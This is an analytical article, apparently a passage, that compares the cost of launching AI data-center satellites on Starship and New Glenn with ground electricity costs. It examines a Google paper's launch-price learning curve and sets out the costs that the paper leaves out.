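SpaceX's recent launches and prices offer a rough test of the curve. The News International's *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin lands massive Amazon deal for 120 rocket launches* (2026) reports that SpaceX has 10,000 active satellites. Even if each weighed only 260 kg, like the early Starlink model, the company has launched at least 3,000 tonnes. According to the curve, its lowest price should now be below about $940 per kilogram, but the lowest in the 2025 paper is $1,800, for Falcon Heavy. SpaceX's costs may well have fallen, but with little competition it can keep the savings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put its profit margin at up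 to 75% and expect rivals such as Blue Origin to reduce it.

Starship has not yet made the flights that the forecast depends on. In November 2026, SpaceX was still prioritizing tests of the rocket. If regular flights begin in 2027, Starship would have to average 200 a year to reach 1,800 by the end of 2035.

The researchers also estimate Starship's cost from its parts. If SpaceX used each rocket once, the cost would be about $460 per kilogram. Using every component ten times would lower it to about $60, and a hundred times to about $15. Fuel alone costs about $8. With ten uses and a 75% margin, the customer would pay about $240. This estimate is more persuasive than the learning curve because it shows that the lower costs depend on SpaceX recovering and quickly reusing both stages of a very large rocket. However, its repair costs are based on Falcon 9, whose upper stage SpaceX throws away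 on every flight.

The forecast is also partly circular. The paper acknowledges that launches are unlikely to grow so fast without large new constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggests orbital AI as one source of demand. At 4 tonnes per satellite, 370,000 tonnes would be about 92,500 example satellites with a combined 9 gigawatts of power. Customers would have to buy many of those launches at prices above $200.

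### From dollars per kilogram to dollars per kilowatt

To compare a launch with an electricity bill, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the launched power price:

launched power price = dollars per kg × kg per kW ÷ years of satellite life

The Starlink v2 mini weighs about 20.5 kg per kilowatt and is assumed to last five years. The paper estimates its launch price at $14,700 per kilowatt per year if launches cost $3,600 per kilogram, and $810 if they cost $200. The price is much higher for designs that weigh more per kilowatt. For a OneWeb internet satellite, it would still be $7,500 per kilowatt per year at $200 per kilogram.

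The researchers compare these figures with the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centers spend on power for each kilowatt of computing. The range covers electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and includes power for cooling and other overhead.

New Glenn's price to Google is secret, but Amazon's order gives a rough guide. Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026) puts the order's value at possibly more than $10 billion, or about $83 million per launch. That average covers both versions of the rocket and may include a very large discount. Other published estimates for New Glenn reach $110 million. At an estimated 29 tonnes per launch from Florida, these prices come to about $2,900 and $3,800 per kilogram.

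| Case | Price per kg | Mass per kW | Launched power price per kW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini on Falcon 9 (2025 paper) | $3,600 | 20.5 kg | $14,700 |
| Starlink v2 mini, future price (2025 paper) | $200 | 20.5 kg | $810 |
| Example satellite, New Glenn at $83 million | $2,900 | 30–50 kg | $17,000–29,000 |
| Example satellite, New Glenn at $110 million | $3,800 | 30–50 kg | $23,000–38,000 |
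| Example satellite, future price | $200 | 30–50 kg | $1,200–2,000 |
| US data-center power (2025 paper) | n/a | n/a | $570–3,000 |

Launching the example satellite on New Glenn would cost at least five times as much as buying power on the ground at the highest price in the range. For a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch price would have to fall to $375 per kilogram to match the most expensive ground power, and to about $70 to match the cheapest.

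These figures understate the satellite's cost because its rack uses only 69 to 85 of the 100 kW, while the ground figures count power that reaches the computers. Correcting for this raises the satellite's cost by 18% to 45%. A satellite that failed after three years instead of five would cost two-thirds more per year.

A lighter design would help as much as a cheaper rocket. Gaalema and colleagues describe integrated panels that weigh 9 kg per kilowatt. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, these would cost only about $360 per kilowatt per year to launch, below the whole range for the ground.

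### The costs left out

This comparison is uneven because a ground electricity bill includes the cost of building the power plant, while the launched power price covers only launch. That price excludes the cost of the satellite's solar array and radiator, which serve as its power plant and cooling system.

The cost of the solar array alone could cancel the advantage. At Gaalema and colleagues' rough prices, 100 kW of cheap silicon cells would cost $1 million to $3 million. Spread over five years, that is $2,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt per year, as much as or more than most US data centers pay for power, even if the launch were free. The expensive cells used on the space station would cost $10,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt per year.

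The array, radiator, spacecraft and launch together would have to cost no more than $1.5 million per satellite to match the cost of the most expensive ground power. At present prices, the launch alone would cost $10 million to $17 million per satellite, with five to eight satellites sharing an $83 million rocket.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave out chips because both kinds of data center need them. This is fair for the purchase price, but the same chips are less productive in orbit. An operator has to launch spares and loses time while finished satellites wait for a rocket. Assuming a rack costs $3 million and is useful for five years, each month of waiting wastes $50,000.

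A data center's building and power connections can serve several generations of chips, but a satellite's solar array and radiator come down with its old computer. A one-gigawatt fleet would need 10,000 of the example satellites. If each lasted five years, the operator would have to replace 2,000 a year, which would take 250 to 400 New Glenn launches. The operator would also pay for ground stations, flight controllers and satellites lost in failed launches. If one launch in ten failed, the cost of each satellite that reached orbit would rise by 11%.

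In the paper, Google says its analysis "does not constitute a full economic analysis" and presents the numbers as evidence that launch costs could stop being prohibitive. The numbers support that conclusion if Starship or a similar rocket becomes cheap, but they do not show that computing in orbit would be cheaper overall.

The comparison also omits the costs of land, a building, cooling equipment and a grid connection for a data center on the ground. At an assumed $10,000 per kilowatt spread over 15 years, these would add about $670 per kilowatt per year, which narrows the gap only a little. A stronger argument for orbit is that a company may be unable to get enough power on the ground at a reasonable price, or may have to wait years for it. In that case, the relevant comparison is with the profit lost by waiting, which could be much larger than an electricity bill.
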